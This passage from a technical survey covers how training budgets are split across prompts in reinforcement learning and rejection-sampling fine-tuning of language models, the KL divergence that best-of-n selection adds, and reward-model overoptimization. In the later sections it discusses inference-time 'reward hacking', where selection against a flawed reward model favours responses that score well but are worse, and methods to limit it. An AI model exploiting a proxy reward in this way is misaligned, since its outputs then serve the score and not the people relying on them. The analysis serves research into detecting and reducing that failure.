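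Some methods use only a cut-off instead of a formula. The algorithm in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) takes a pilot for each prompt, keeps the prompts whose measured pass rate lies between two thresholds, selects from these, and gives each selected prompt the same number of further draws. It also trains on the pilot draws. If the pilot had 8 draws and the thresholds excluded only rates of 0 and 1, the algorithm would keep the prompt with p = 0.01 8% of the time.

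### The rules compared on 192 draws

The table assumes that the true pass rates are known and that gradient sizes are equal. The last two columns show the chance that the hardest prompt gets no accepted response and how many of the three prompts get at least one, on average.

| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | None at p = 0.01 | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/p | 4 | 17 | 171 | 18% | 2.59 |
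| Coverage | 8 | 36 | 148 | 23% | 2.75 |
| Proportional to 1/√p | 19 | 41 | 132 | 27% | 2.72 |
| Knapsack RL | 13 | 54 | 125 | 28% | 2.71 |
| Equal draws | 64 | 64 | 64 | 53% | 2.47 |
| GVM-RAFT with penalty | 36 | 78 | 78 | 46% | 2.54 |
| Proportional to √(p(1−p)), as in VIP | 107 | 64 | 21 | 81% | 2.19 |

The 1/p rule equalises the number of accepted responses across prompts, but it gives the harder prompts too much of the budget for the best coverage, leaving the two easier prompts with a real chance of having no accepted responses. The coverage, 1/√p and Knapsack RL rules are derived differently but cover almost the same number of prompts.

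The two rules that minimise noise give the hardest prompt very different numbers of draws. GVM-RAFT's rule without the penalty, 1/√p, gives it 132, while VIP's gives it 21. The rules differ because they are built for estimating different gradients, not because GVM-RAFT uses only accepted responses while VIP compares passes with failures. VIP's figure is for RLOO, which follows the gradient of p itself. A hard prompt contributes little to that gradient, so its noise is small and extra draws reduce the total noise very little. GVM-RAFT follows the gradient of $\ln p$, which is $\nabla p/p$. Dividing by p = 0.01 multiplies the signal by 100 and the variance by 10,000.

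If VIP and GVM-RAFT swapped objectives, their allocations would nearly swap too. If a developer divided VIP's update by p to follow $\ln p$, the square-root rule would make draws proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, giving 14, 41 and 137. If GVM-RAFT followed plain p instead, its draws would be proportional to $\sqrt p$, giving 121, 54 and 17. A developer therefore has to decide how much each prompt should count before choosing a formula that minimises noise.

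The saving also depends on the objective. To match the noise of the best allocation in this example, equal sampling would need 58% more draws if the objective is $\ln p$ and 30% more if it is plain p. These savings don't require accurate pass rates. If the developer estimates the hardest prompt's pass rate at 0.05, five times the true value, the 1/√p rule gives the prompts 30, 67 and 95 draws, and the variance is only about 15% above the minimum. An estimate of exactly zero is much worse, because VIP's formula (apart from its minimum of three draws) and GVM-RAFT's penalty both then give the prompt no draws.

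### Does less noise lead to better models?

Yao and colleagues tested their allocation on two math models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used it with GRPO and with RAFT++, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that corrects for how the model has changed since it generated the samples. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Model | Training method | Equal draws (%) | GVM allocation (%) |
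|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | RAFT++ | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 38.1 | 40.4 |
| 7B | RAFT++ | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| 7B | GRPO | 49.1 | 49.9 |

The smaller model gained two to three points, but the larger one did about as well as it would have with equal sampling. Yao and colleagues emphasise speed instead. With the smaller model, their method reached a given accuracy in about half as many updates when the average budget was 8 draws per prompt, and a quarter as many when it was 32.

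With the pilot included, each update uses twice as many draws, so the twofold speed-up disappears and the fourfold speed-up becomes twofold. The method must also calculate gradients for the accepted pilot responses to estimate G. It can still save time if updates take much longer than sampling, but the results don't show that a developer with a budget of 8 draws per prompt should use another 8 for a pilot.

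The GRPO result may come partly from giving some prompts more weight, as well as from lower noise. To give a prompt n draws, Yao and colleagues copy it n/4 times and sample a group of four for each copy. Each copy adds a group to the update, so prompts with more draws also get more weight. At p = 0.01, only 4% of these groups would contain a pass, so most of the hardest prompt's extra draws would produce no update.

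The VIP paper has a fairer comparison, because its predictor needs no separate pilot and both methods it compares use the same total number of draws. It trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for two passes over 17,000 math problems, with an average of 8 or 16 draws per problem. It did this with two training methods, RLOO and Dr. GRPO, for a total of 12 pairs of runs, and tested the trained models on AIME 2024 and 2025 with 32 draws per problem.

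Average accuracy rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 draws rose in 20 and fell in three. The gains were often large. For example, with RLOO and 8 draws per problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 3.4% to 9.7%.

Much of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline, since Dr. GRPO reached 7.9% with equal sampling on the same model. The paper also tried dividing the draws in this setting in inverse proportion to accuracy, which gave 6.8%, and to variance, which gave 4.9%. These rules all beat equal sampling even though they favour very different prompts, which also suggests that the RLOO run with equal sampling was unusually weak.

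Other comparisons also suggest that results varied a lot between runs. Doubling the budget of the 7-billion-parameter RLOO run with equal sampling lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.0% to 14.8%. In another pair of runs, VIP reduced the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once from 45% to 34%, a difference of only about three problems. The overall pattern favours VIP, but the individual gains are too noisy to show how much it helps.

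VIP also improved results outside mathematics, when a 3-billion-parameter model learned to use a search tool for questions that require combining several facts. On Bamboogle, a test of these questions, VIP raised the share of exactly correct answers from 20.0% to 23.2% when training used Dr. GRPO, and from 10.4% to 17.6% when it used RLOO. The prediction and allocation added about 1% to training time.

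### Gradient size and reward

VIP assumes that the length of a response's gradient is uncorrelated with its reward, and that lengths vary equally on every prompt. The paper reports statistical tests that support both assumptions. Training works only if passing and failing responses push the model differently, which is compatible with the first assumption because equally long gradients can point in different directions. But VIP's analysis keeps only the lengths, so its update averages zero. The rule therefore accounts for how noisy a prompt is but not how much the model could learn from it.

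The allocation can change a good deal if passing responses have longer gradients. Let $G_1^2$ and $G_0^2$ be the mean squared gradient lengths of passing and failing responses. In a large group with rewards of 1 and 0, the noise from one draw is roughly

$$a\approx p(1-p)\left[(1-p)G_1^2+pG_0^2\right].$$

On a hard prompt, the rare passing responses contribute nearly all of the bracketed expression's value. If passing responses had gradients twice as long as failing responses on the hardest of the three example prompts, and equally long on the other two, the hardest prompt's budget would rise from 21 draws to 38.

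Yao and colleagues found that accepted responses tend to have larger gradients on prompts with low pass rates, though with many exceptions. This is plausible, because $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$ is usually larger when the model assigns y a low probability. The comparison table assumes equal gradient sizes, so it probably gives the hardest prompt too few draws under both noise rules.

The size of the shortfall depends on whether the developer sums gradients over all the tokens in a response or averages them. Summing sends more draws to hard prompts. Yao and colleagues use the sum, while VIP's analysis uses the average, so even with the same objective the two methods would give different estimates of which prompts are noisy.

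### Results for mixed groups and coverage

Li and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and an average of 8 draws per prompt. Their allocation gave some prompts as many as 93 draws without raising the total number of draws. It also increased the share of draws that contributed to the update by about 20% to 40%.

They report average gains of roughly 2 to 4 points over GRPO on math and science benchmarks. One of the averages appears to be wrong. The paper gives GRPO's average for the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model as 59.2, but it should be 61.3 if AIME counts twice, the weighting that reproduces the other averages. With this correction, the gains for the four models are 3.8, 2.3, 1.9 and 0.6 points.

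The allocation mattered more with a smaller budget. With an average of 4 draws per prompt, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 39.8 to 45.5. GRPO needed 8 draws per prompt to reach 45.2, which supports the claim that equal sampling would need about twice as many draws, but this comparison covers only one model.

The extra draws did little for the hardest prompts. At the end of the 7-billion-parameter run, the model still failed every draw on 3,596 of the 17,917 training problems, compared with 3,793 under GRPO. It had solved 577 of those 3,596 at least once during training, so at least that many were solvable. Most of the improvement seems to have come from prompts that the model could already solve sometimes.

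HORA is aimed more directly at coverage. Wang and colleagues gave GRPO and HORA the same average budget of 32 draws per prompt, including HORA's pilot draws. They divided each prompt's loss by its number of draws so that prompts with larger budgets didn't get more weight. The table shows accuracy with one draw (Pass@1) and coverage with many draws (Pass@K, where K is 256 for MATH-500 and 1,024 for AIME 2025), all in percent.

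| Model and test | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, HORA | Pass@K, untrained | Pass@K, GRPO | Pass@K, HORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 90.4 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| 3B, AIME 2025 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

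Across three model sizes and four benchmarks, HORA had better coverage than GRPO in 10 of 12 comparisons and worse coverage in one. HORA's accuracy with one draw was about the same as GRPO's for the two smaller models and higher for the largest. In several cases GRPO reduced coverage below that of the untrained model, and HORA recovered some or all of the loss.

The large gains on AIME may be partly due to chance, because random guessing would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 draws. The models don't guess evenly, but a model with more varied guesses will hit more right answers by chance, and the HORA run's output stayed more varied than the GRPO run's. The gains on MATH-500, which has far more problems, were a point or less.

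The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' direct comparison of allocation rules on the 3-billion-parameter model. With 1,024 draws per problem on AIME 2025, HORA solved 21 of the 30 problems, GRPO solved 19, VIP's rule solved 18, and DARS solved 15. DARS is an earlier method that gives hard prompts extra draws up to a cap. HORA and VIP's rule were about equal up to 128 draws. The order at 1,024 draws is what the formulas would predict, since VIP's rule gives hard prompts the fewest draws, but the differences are only a few problems. DARS may also have scored lower because its schedule didn't always use the full budget.

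Sending all the remaining draws to prompts with no successes in the pilot worked worse than HORA. This approach solved 17 of the AIME 2025 problems and lowered single-draw accuracy on all four benchmarks, including by 3.0 points on MATH-500. Prompts with some successes evidently also need more than their 8 pilot draws.

In the 7-billion-parameter run, the 15% of prompts that failed all 8 pilot draws received 58% of the remaining budget. They got 104 further draws each on average, of which about 3.6 passed. That is a pass rate of about 3.5%, so the 10% that the uniform prior implies after 8 failures was about three times too high. Wang and colleagues also tried five learned priors, including one that used VIP's Gaussian process, but none was consistently better than the uniform prior.

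HORA needs a fairly large budget to make a difference. With an average of 16 draws per prompt, half of which went to the pilot, it solved the same number of AIME 2025 problems as GRPO. Waiting for the pilot to finish added 7% to the time per step for the 3-billion-parameter model and nothing measurable for the larger one, partly because HORA's software skipped groups with identical rewards before the update and GRPO's didn't.

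### Spending across training rounds

All of these formulas divide a budget fixed for each training step. *CERO* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the total for the whole run and lets the amount per round vary. Every selected prompt gets a group of 8 draws, so a prompt can receive more draws only by being selected more often.

CERO scores each prompt based on its predicted $p(1-p)$ and how many draws it has already had. In each round, it selects the prompts whose scores are above a shared threshold, starting with the highest, up to a limit. The threshold rises for the next round if CERO selects more than the average number of prompts, and falls if it selects fewer. A prompt's score tends to fall when it is selected and recover when it is not.

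Zong and colleagues trained three models with 256,000 draws each, spread over 500 rounds. As a control, they repeated CERO's schedule with its prompt choices shuffled at random. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Knapsack RL | CERO | CERO, prompts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| 4B | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 43.9 |
| 7B | 40.2 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 40.2 |

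Zong and colleagues also tested Knapsack RL independently, with mixed results. It beat GRPO by about 1.5 points on the two larger models but did slightly worse than GRPO on the smallest, where Li and colleagues had found their largest gain. Zong and colleagues used half as many training problems and a quarter as many draws per round as Li and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. With 16 draws, Knapsack RL had higher coverage than CERO on the 4-billion-parameter model (67.1% versus 65.5%).

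CERO did produce more useful groups. In the run with the smallest model, 57% of its groups contained both passes and failures, compared with 53% when the prompts were shuffled and 49% for Knapsack RL. It selected prompts with predicted pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 about 1.7 times as often as random selection, so, like VIP, it favours prompts of medium difficulty over hard ones.

The benefit of varying the number of draws over time is less clear. Averaged over three runs of the smallest model, CERO scored 32.3, and a version that made the same number of draws in every round scored 31.1. The difference is less than twice its standard error. CERO also stayed close to a uniform schedule. At its furthest, it was 1,920 draws ahead, less than 1% of the total.

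The final division among prompts was also fairly even. Over the whole run, 58% of prompts received 24 draws, 28% received 32 and 15% received 40, while under GRPO nearly all received 24 or 32. CERO's totals are far more equal than those of any other unequal allocation in the comparison table, so its gains, if they are real, must come mostly from the timing of each prompt's draws.

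## How far selection moves each prompt's outputs

KL divergence measures how far a prompt's kept responses are from the model's ordinary output. It depends on how the developer uses the responses sampled for that prompt, and it has a simple formula for the common designs.

### Keeping any response that passes

Suppose the developer keeps an accepted response at random. Selection then removes the failing responses and multiplies the probability of every passing one by 1/p. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, so

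$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln\frac1p.$$

For the three example prompts, this gives 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61 nats. The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula because an accepted response has the same distribution whether it came on the first draw or the five-hundredth. With a pass-or-fail filter, extra draws make a prompt more likely to appear in the data without moving its responses further from the model.

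Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that ln(1/p) is also the smallest divergence possible if every returned response has to pass.

The developer has to estimate ln(1/p), and the logarithm of an estimated pass rate is biased. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an unbiased estimate for sampling that stops at the first pass. If the pass comes on draw M, the estimate is

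$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{M-1}.$$

The same idea works for a quota of m passes. If the developer reaches the quota on draw N, the sum runs from 1/m to 1/(N − 1). For example, reaching a quota of 4 on draw 400 gives an estimate of 4.73 nats. A cap on draws brings back the bias, because the runs that would have given the highest estimates end before reaching the quota. With a quota of one and a cap of 64, the estimates from successful runs at p = 0.01 average 3.58 nats instead of 4.61.

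### Keeping the best of several

Now suppose the developer collects m accepted responses and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Let u be the share of accepted responses that score below a given one. The best of m has density $mu^{m-1}$ in u, so selection multiplies a response's probability by $mu^{m-1}/p$. The average of ln u under this density is −1/m, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln\frac1p+\ln m-\frac{m-1}{m}$$

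if no two responses have the same score. The filter contributes the first term and the ranking contributes the rest. With a quota of 4, the ranking adds 0.64 nats to each prompt, for totals of 1.33, 2.94 and 5.24.

A system that answers users may have to return something even if every draw fails. It can rank the draws by whether they pass and then by score, and return the top one. This is ordinary best-of-n with the filter built into the ranking, so the pass rate drops out:

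$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With 64 draws, the bound is 3.17 nats for every prompt. At p = 0.01, this is less than the 4.61 nats for a passing response, because all 64 draws fail 53% of the time and the system then returns a failing response.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound and that the gap can grow without limit. Their simplest example is a model that gives two answers with equal probability, one of which scores higher. When n is large, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, so the divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising. The formula is accurate when even the most likely response is so rare that n draws will hardly ever include the same response twice. Long answers usually meet this condition, but answers to a question such as the capital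 of France do not.

Ties have the same effect. Suppose the developer has only a pass-or-fail filter, makes 64 draws at p = 0.01, and returns a random pass if there is one and a random failure otherwise. The returned response passes with probability 0.474, so the divergence is

$$0.474\ln\frac{0.474}{0.01}+0.526\ln\frac{0.526}{0.99}\approx1.50\text{ nats},$$

less than half of the bound.

### Equal draws, equal quotas and equal KL

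The table compares the designs in nats, with a simple average over the three prompts. The third row is filtered best-of-n, so its figures describe only cases where at least one draw passes.

| Design | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random accepted response | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 2.53 |
| Best of 4 accepted | 1.33 | 2.94 | 5.24 | 3.17 |
| Best accepted of 64 draws | 3.17 | 3.18 | 4.62 | 3.66 |
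| Best of 64, always returned | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Random pass from 64, or else a random failure | 0.69 | 2.29 | 1.50 | 1.49 |

If the developer keeps every accepted response or the best of a fixed number, selection moves the hardest prompt's responses 3.9 nats further than the easiest prompt's under both equal draws and equal quotas. The two designs differ in how often the hardest prompt appears in the data.

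A developer could aim for equal KL across prompts instead. If every returned response has to pass, the target can't be lower than 4.61 nats, the KL for the hardest prompt (p = 0.01), so the easier prompts would have to move further. To reach that target, the developer would keep the best of about 135 accepted responses at p = 0.5 and the best of 26 at p = 0.1. That takes about 270 and 260 draws, compared with 100 for a single acceptance at p = 0.01. The developer would use 84% of the draws to make easy prompts' responses more unusual, which is hard to justify. With a lower target, some returned responses would have to fail. For example, keeping the hardest prompt at 2.30 nats would require at least 36% of its returned responses to fail.

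Always returning the best of n draws is the more natural way to get equal KL, and it suits a system that has to answer every user. But it's a poor way to build training data, because more than half of the hardest prompt's examples would be wrong.

An average over prompts hides these differences. Keeping the best of 4 accepted responses averages 3.17 nats but ranges from 1.33 to 5.24 across prompts, while always returning the best of 64 draws gives 3.17 nats on every prompt. An average over responses can be even more misleading. If the developer makes 64 draws per prompt and pools all the accepted responses, the easiest prompt supplies 82% of them and the average is 1.02 nats, even though the few responses from the hardest prompt are at 4.61.

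A large divergence isn't harmful in itself. The filter contributes ln(1/p), the minimum for any method whose outputs always pass, and this does no harm if the filter is accurate. The ranking's contribution depends on the reward score, which is usually a model's estimate of quality.

### When higher scores stop meaning better responses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one reward model as the true measure of quality, trained others to imitate it, and selected responses with the imitations. As selection became stronger, the imitation's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then often fell. For best-of-n they described the change in true score as

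$$d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. It describes an average over prompts, and they calculated the divergence from n alone.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring response is often one that the reward model scores too high, and drawing more responses creates more chances for such errors. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true quality starts to fall.

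They also present a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If a response is correct only when its score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, best-of-n accuracy changes direction twice. It rises to 60% at n = 3, falls below 1% by n = 60 and rises again to 63% at n = 10,000.

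Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more careful version. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at score percentile u. The expected quality of best-of-n is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du,$$

and V can't turn more often than Q does. If quality rises with score up to some percentile and falls after it, best-of-n has at most one peak. The formula also shows how much depends on the very top of the ranking. At n = 64, 47% of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so a fault there can ruin selection while barely affecting the reward model's average accuracy.

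The kind of errors the reward model makes determines whether Q starts to fall. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true quality, best-of-n keeps improving. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, an extreme score may carry almost no information about quality, and best-of-n can fall back to the quality of a random response. It can do even worse than random if the reward model's errors vary most on bad responses.

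Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in practice. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six involved the same programming benchmark. One of these reward models did best at n = 2 and was 6 percentage points worse by n = 32. Three others did worse with any selection than with a single draw, by 8 to 17 points at n = 32.

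A developer with some labelled responses can check for this by measuring quality near the top of the ranking. In held-out data, using this check to limit n raised accuracy by about 9 points in the six failing combinations. But a reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted almost as well where a limit would help, so the check adds less than the theory might suggest. Neither test covers values of n larger than the pool of labelled responses.

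### Does the turning point differ between prompts?

There is little direct evidence on individual prompts, because most studies report an average over a benchmark. An average can hide a prompt whose results get worse after two draws while others are still improving. The results above do show large differences between tasks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also shows large differences, using one reward model to select among up to 512 responses from a model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

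| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 |

Selection hurt results most on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the highest-scoring of 512 responses was almost always wrong. This is consistent with reward models being less reliable on harder or less familiar prompts, but three benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

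Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse single prompts. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct responses have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all normally distributed. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and later falls. The two groups' top scores are about equal at

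$$n^\star=\exp\left[\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right].$$

The formula's n* varies between prompts with their score distributions. It doesn't depend on how often the model is correct, although the best n does. Suppose correct responses have scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and wrong responses have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The formula gives about 3,000 draws for every prompt with these scores. A numerical calculation puts the best n at about 25 if the true success rate q is 0.5, and about 90 if q is 0.01. In this example, a higher score stops favouring correct responses above 3.6, and a prompt with few correct responses needs more draws to reach scores that high. Yano and colleagues say that n* isn't the exact optimum, and here it is far too large.

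The two peaks are also at different KL divergences, about 2.3 and 3.5 nats, so neither equal draws nor equal KL would stop both prompts at their best points. The harder prompt peaks later here only because the reward model scores both prompts in the same way. If the reward model were less accurate on hard prompts, as the BigBench-Hard result suggests, hard prompts could peak first.

Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 draws for a prompt, the rule fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the higher distribution as the correct responses. It stops if the lower distribution is wider and the number of draws has passed the estimated n*. They tested the rule on Brown and colleagues' sets of 10,000 responses per problem. For the reward model most affected by overoptimization, the rule was more accurate than a fixed n on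 the datasets where accuracy fell, and it used fewer draws. Stopping early didn't help on datasets where accuracy kept rising.

That is the closest thing to evidence that prompts benefit from different limits, but it's indirect, because a well-chosen fixed limit for each dataset might have done as well. The rule could also fail badly on a prompt where wrong responses score higher on average than correct ones, because it would treat the wrong ones as correct.

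### Limiting overoptimization

The simplest remedy is to choose n using labelled data. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of responses with both reward scores and true scores and finds the n that maximizes expected true quality. Choosing a separate n for every prompt this way would make little sense, because a developer with true scores for a prompt's responses could use those scores to select responses instead. Grouping prompts by estimated pass rate or by task, and choosing one n for each group, seems a reasonable compromise.

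Another approach, soft best-of-n, picks among the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$ for a response with score r. At λ = 0 this is an ordinary draw from the model, and it approaches best-of-n as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with a simulated reward model that misjudged only the top 5% of responses. With a well-chosen λ, it gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also found that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

 

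*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that softening selection gave only a modest benefit for robot-control models choosing among 75 candidate actions at a time. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of the safety constraints.

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, makes the number of responses random instead. It samples a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and returns the best of that many responses. If scores are spread evenly, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for a given expected score. This makes it an efficient way to raise the reward model's score, but it still overoptimizes if the average number of responses is too high.

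Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract its prediction error from the reward. The error is larger for unusual responses, so their scores fall more. At n = 512, this penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. The penalty alone gave 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so including the reward model lowered accuracy on that benchmark. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because in their examples the penalty favoured responses that gave the answer in the required form.

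Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the selected response to an ordinary one. It gets worse if n is too large. Their alternative penalises selection for making responses more than M times as likely as before, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. If M were a strict limit, the best policy would accept only the top 1/M of scores, which is a filter with pass rate 1/M. With M = 20, that filter's divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, however many draws the developer makes.

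### From selected data to the trained model

These figures describe the selected responses. A model trained on them may end up closer to the original model or much further away. If it learned the distribution of passing responses perfectly, it would be ln(1/p) from the original on each prompt. But training uses only a sample of that distribution, which for a hard prompt may be a single response.

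Suppose that response has 500 tokens and the original model gave each one a log-probability of −0.5 on average. A model that memorised the response and always repeated it would be 250 nats from the original on that prompt, although selection accounts for only 4.61 nats. Many training passes over a small dataset push the model towards such memorisation. Extra draws can therefore help, because more accepted responses represent the filtered distribution better, even though they don't change its distance from the original model.

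The trained model's divergence matters partly because it may predict forgetting, the loss of older abilities during training on a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, some by reinforcement learning and some by fine-tuning on outside data. The models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less when both kinds performed equally well on the new task. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in a small image-labelling experiment, and 71% in language models with 3 billion parameters.

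In one comparison especially relevant to rejection sampling, they trained a model only on its own correct answers, sampling new ones as it changed. It forgot roughly as little as a model trained with GRPO, so the benefit apparently came from using the model's own responses rather than from learning to avoid wrong ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also uses the model's own responses, but a single round keeps training on samples drawn before the model changed, so the result may not fully carry over.

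Other work complicates the link between divergence and forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill than a fine-tuned one, even though its output divergence was larger. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which fine-tuning only on new data removes the old behaviour entirely, while mixing in old data preserves that behaviour in the same proportion as the old data in the mix. KL divergence on the new task looks like a useful warning sign, but it doesn't replace testing the old abilities.

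The direction of the divergence also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best predictions by averaging over the original model's responses, whereas the selection formulas average over the selected ones. Averaging over the original responses makes the divergence infinite for a perfect filter, which gives failing responses zero probability. The divergence is finite for a trained model that still fails sometimes, but the two directions can rank prompts differently. In this table, training changes how often the model passes but not the relative probabilities among passing responses or among failing ones.

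| Change in pass rate | Average over trained model's responses | Average over original model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.5 | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |
| From 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |

The hard prompt's outputs moved further by the first measure, but the easy prompt's outputs moved further by the second, so a report should state which direction it uses.

### Measuring the trained model prompt by prompt

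To estimate the divergence for a prompt x, the developer samples k responses from the trained model and computes the log-probability of each under both models:

$$\hat D(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\ln\pi_{\text{trained}}(y_i\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{original}}(y_i\mid x)\right].$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and both models need the same temperature and other sampling settings. For the opposite direction, the developer samples from the original model and swaps the two terms. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative when there are few responses.

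A less noisy version sums the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each step of the response, instead of summing each token's log-ratio. It has the same average because the KL divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. It takes more memory because it needs the probabilities of every possible next token.

The result is easier to interpret next to the smallest divergence that could explain the prompt's new pass rate. If training raised the pass rate from p to P, that minimum is

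$$P\ln\frac Pp+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}.$$

For the hardest prompt, reaching a pass rate of P = 0.5 requires a divergence of at least 1.61 nats. If the measured divergence is 2 nats, the model has mostly shifted towards responses that pass. If it is 40 nats, most of the change has some other cause, such as memorised wording or a new style. Long responses can build up a large divergence from many tiny changes, so it helps to report divergence per token as well.

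The developer should group the results by each prompt's pass rate before training, because a single average could hide a large divergence on the hard prompts. Each group should include some prompts held out of training. If the divergence is large only on the training prompts, the model has probably memorised their responses. If it is just as large on the held-out prompts, the change has spread to similar prompts.

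## Drawing more samples or selecting more strictly

Once some responses to a prompt have passed, further draws can give the developer more examples or better ones. The developer can keep every accepted response, keep the best of m by reward score, or raise the minimum score so that fewer responses pass. Keeping every accepted response takes the fewest draws per example. The other two methods discard most of the accepted responses to get higher scores, and those two methods give different results from the same number of draws.

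### Best of four or the top quarter

Suppose the reward scores of a prompt's accepted responses follow a normal distribution, and the developer wants to keep one accepted response in four. The developer can collect accepted responses in groups of four and keep the best of each, or keep every accepted response that scores above the 75th percentile, which is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. Both methods need 4/p draws per kept response, or 8, 40 and 400 draws for the three example prompts.

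The table gives the average score of the kept responses, in standard deviations above the mean score of accepted responses, and the KL divergence that selection adds to the filter's ln(1/p).

| Rule | Draws per kept response | Gain in score | Added KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 1/p | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 4/p | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Best 4 of 16 | 4/p | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Top-quarter threshold | 4/p | 1.27 | 1.39 |
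| Best of 10 | 10/p | 1.54 | 1.40 |

The threshold gains more than best of 4 because good responses aren't spread evenly across the groups. About 32% of groups contain no response from the top quarter, and best of 4 keeps a weaker one from each of them. Other groups contain two or more, and best of 4 discards all but one. Ranking larger groups reduces this loss, so keeping the best 4 of 16 gains more than best of 4 but less than the threshold.

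The threshold also produces more than twice the KL divergence. Best of 10 has about the same divergence as the threshold and gains 1.54 instead of 1.27, but it needs 2.5 times as many draws. The largest possible gain at a divergence of 1.39 nats is $\sqrt{2\times1.39}$, or 1.67, so best of 10 is close to the limit. A threshold is therefore better when draws are scarce, and best-of-m is better when the developer wants to limit the divergence. Both gains are in the reward model's score, which may stop tracking quality at high scores.

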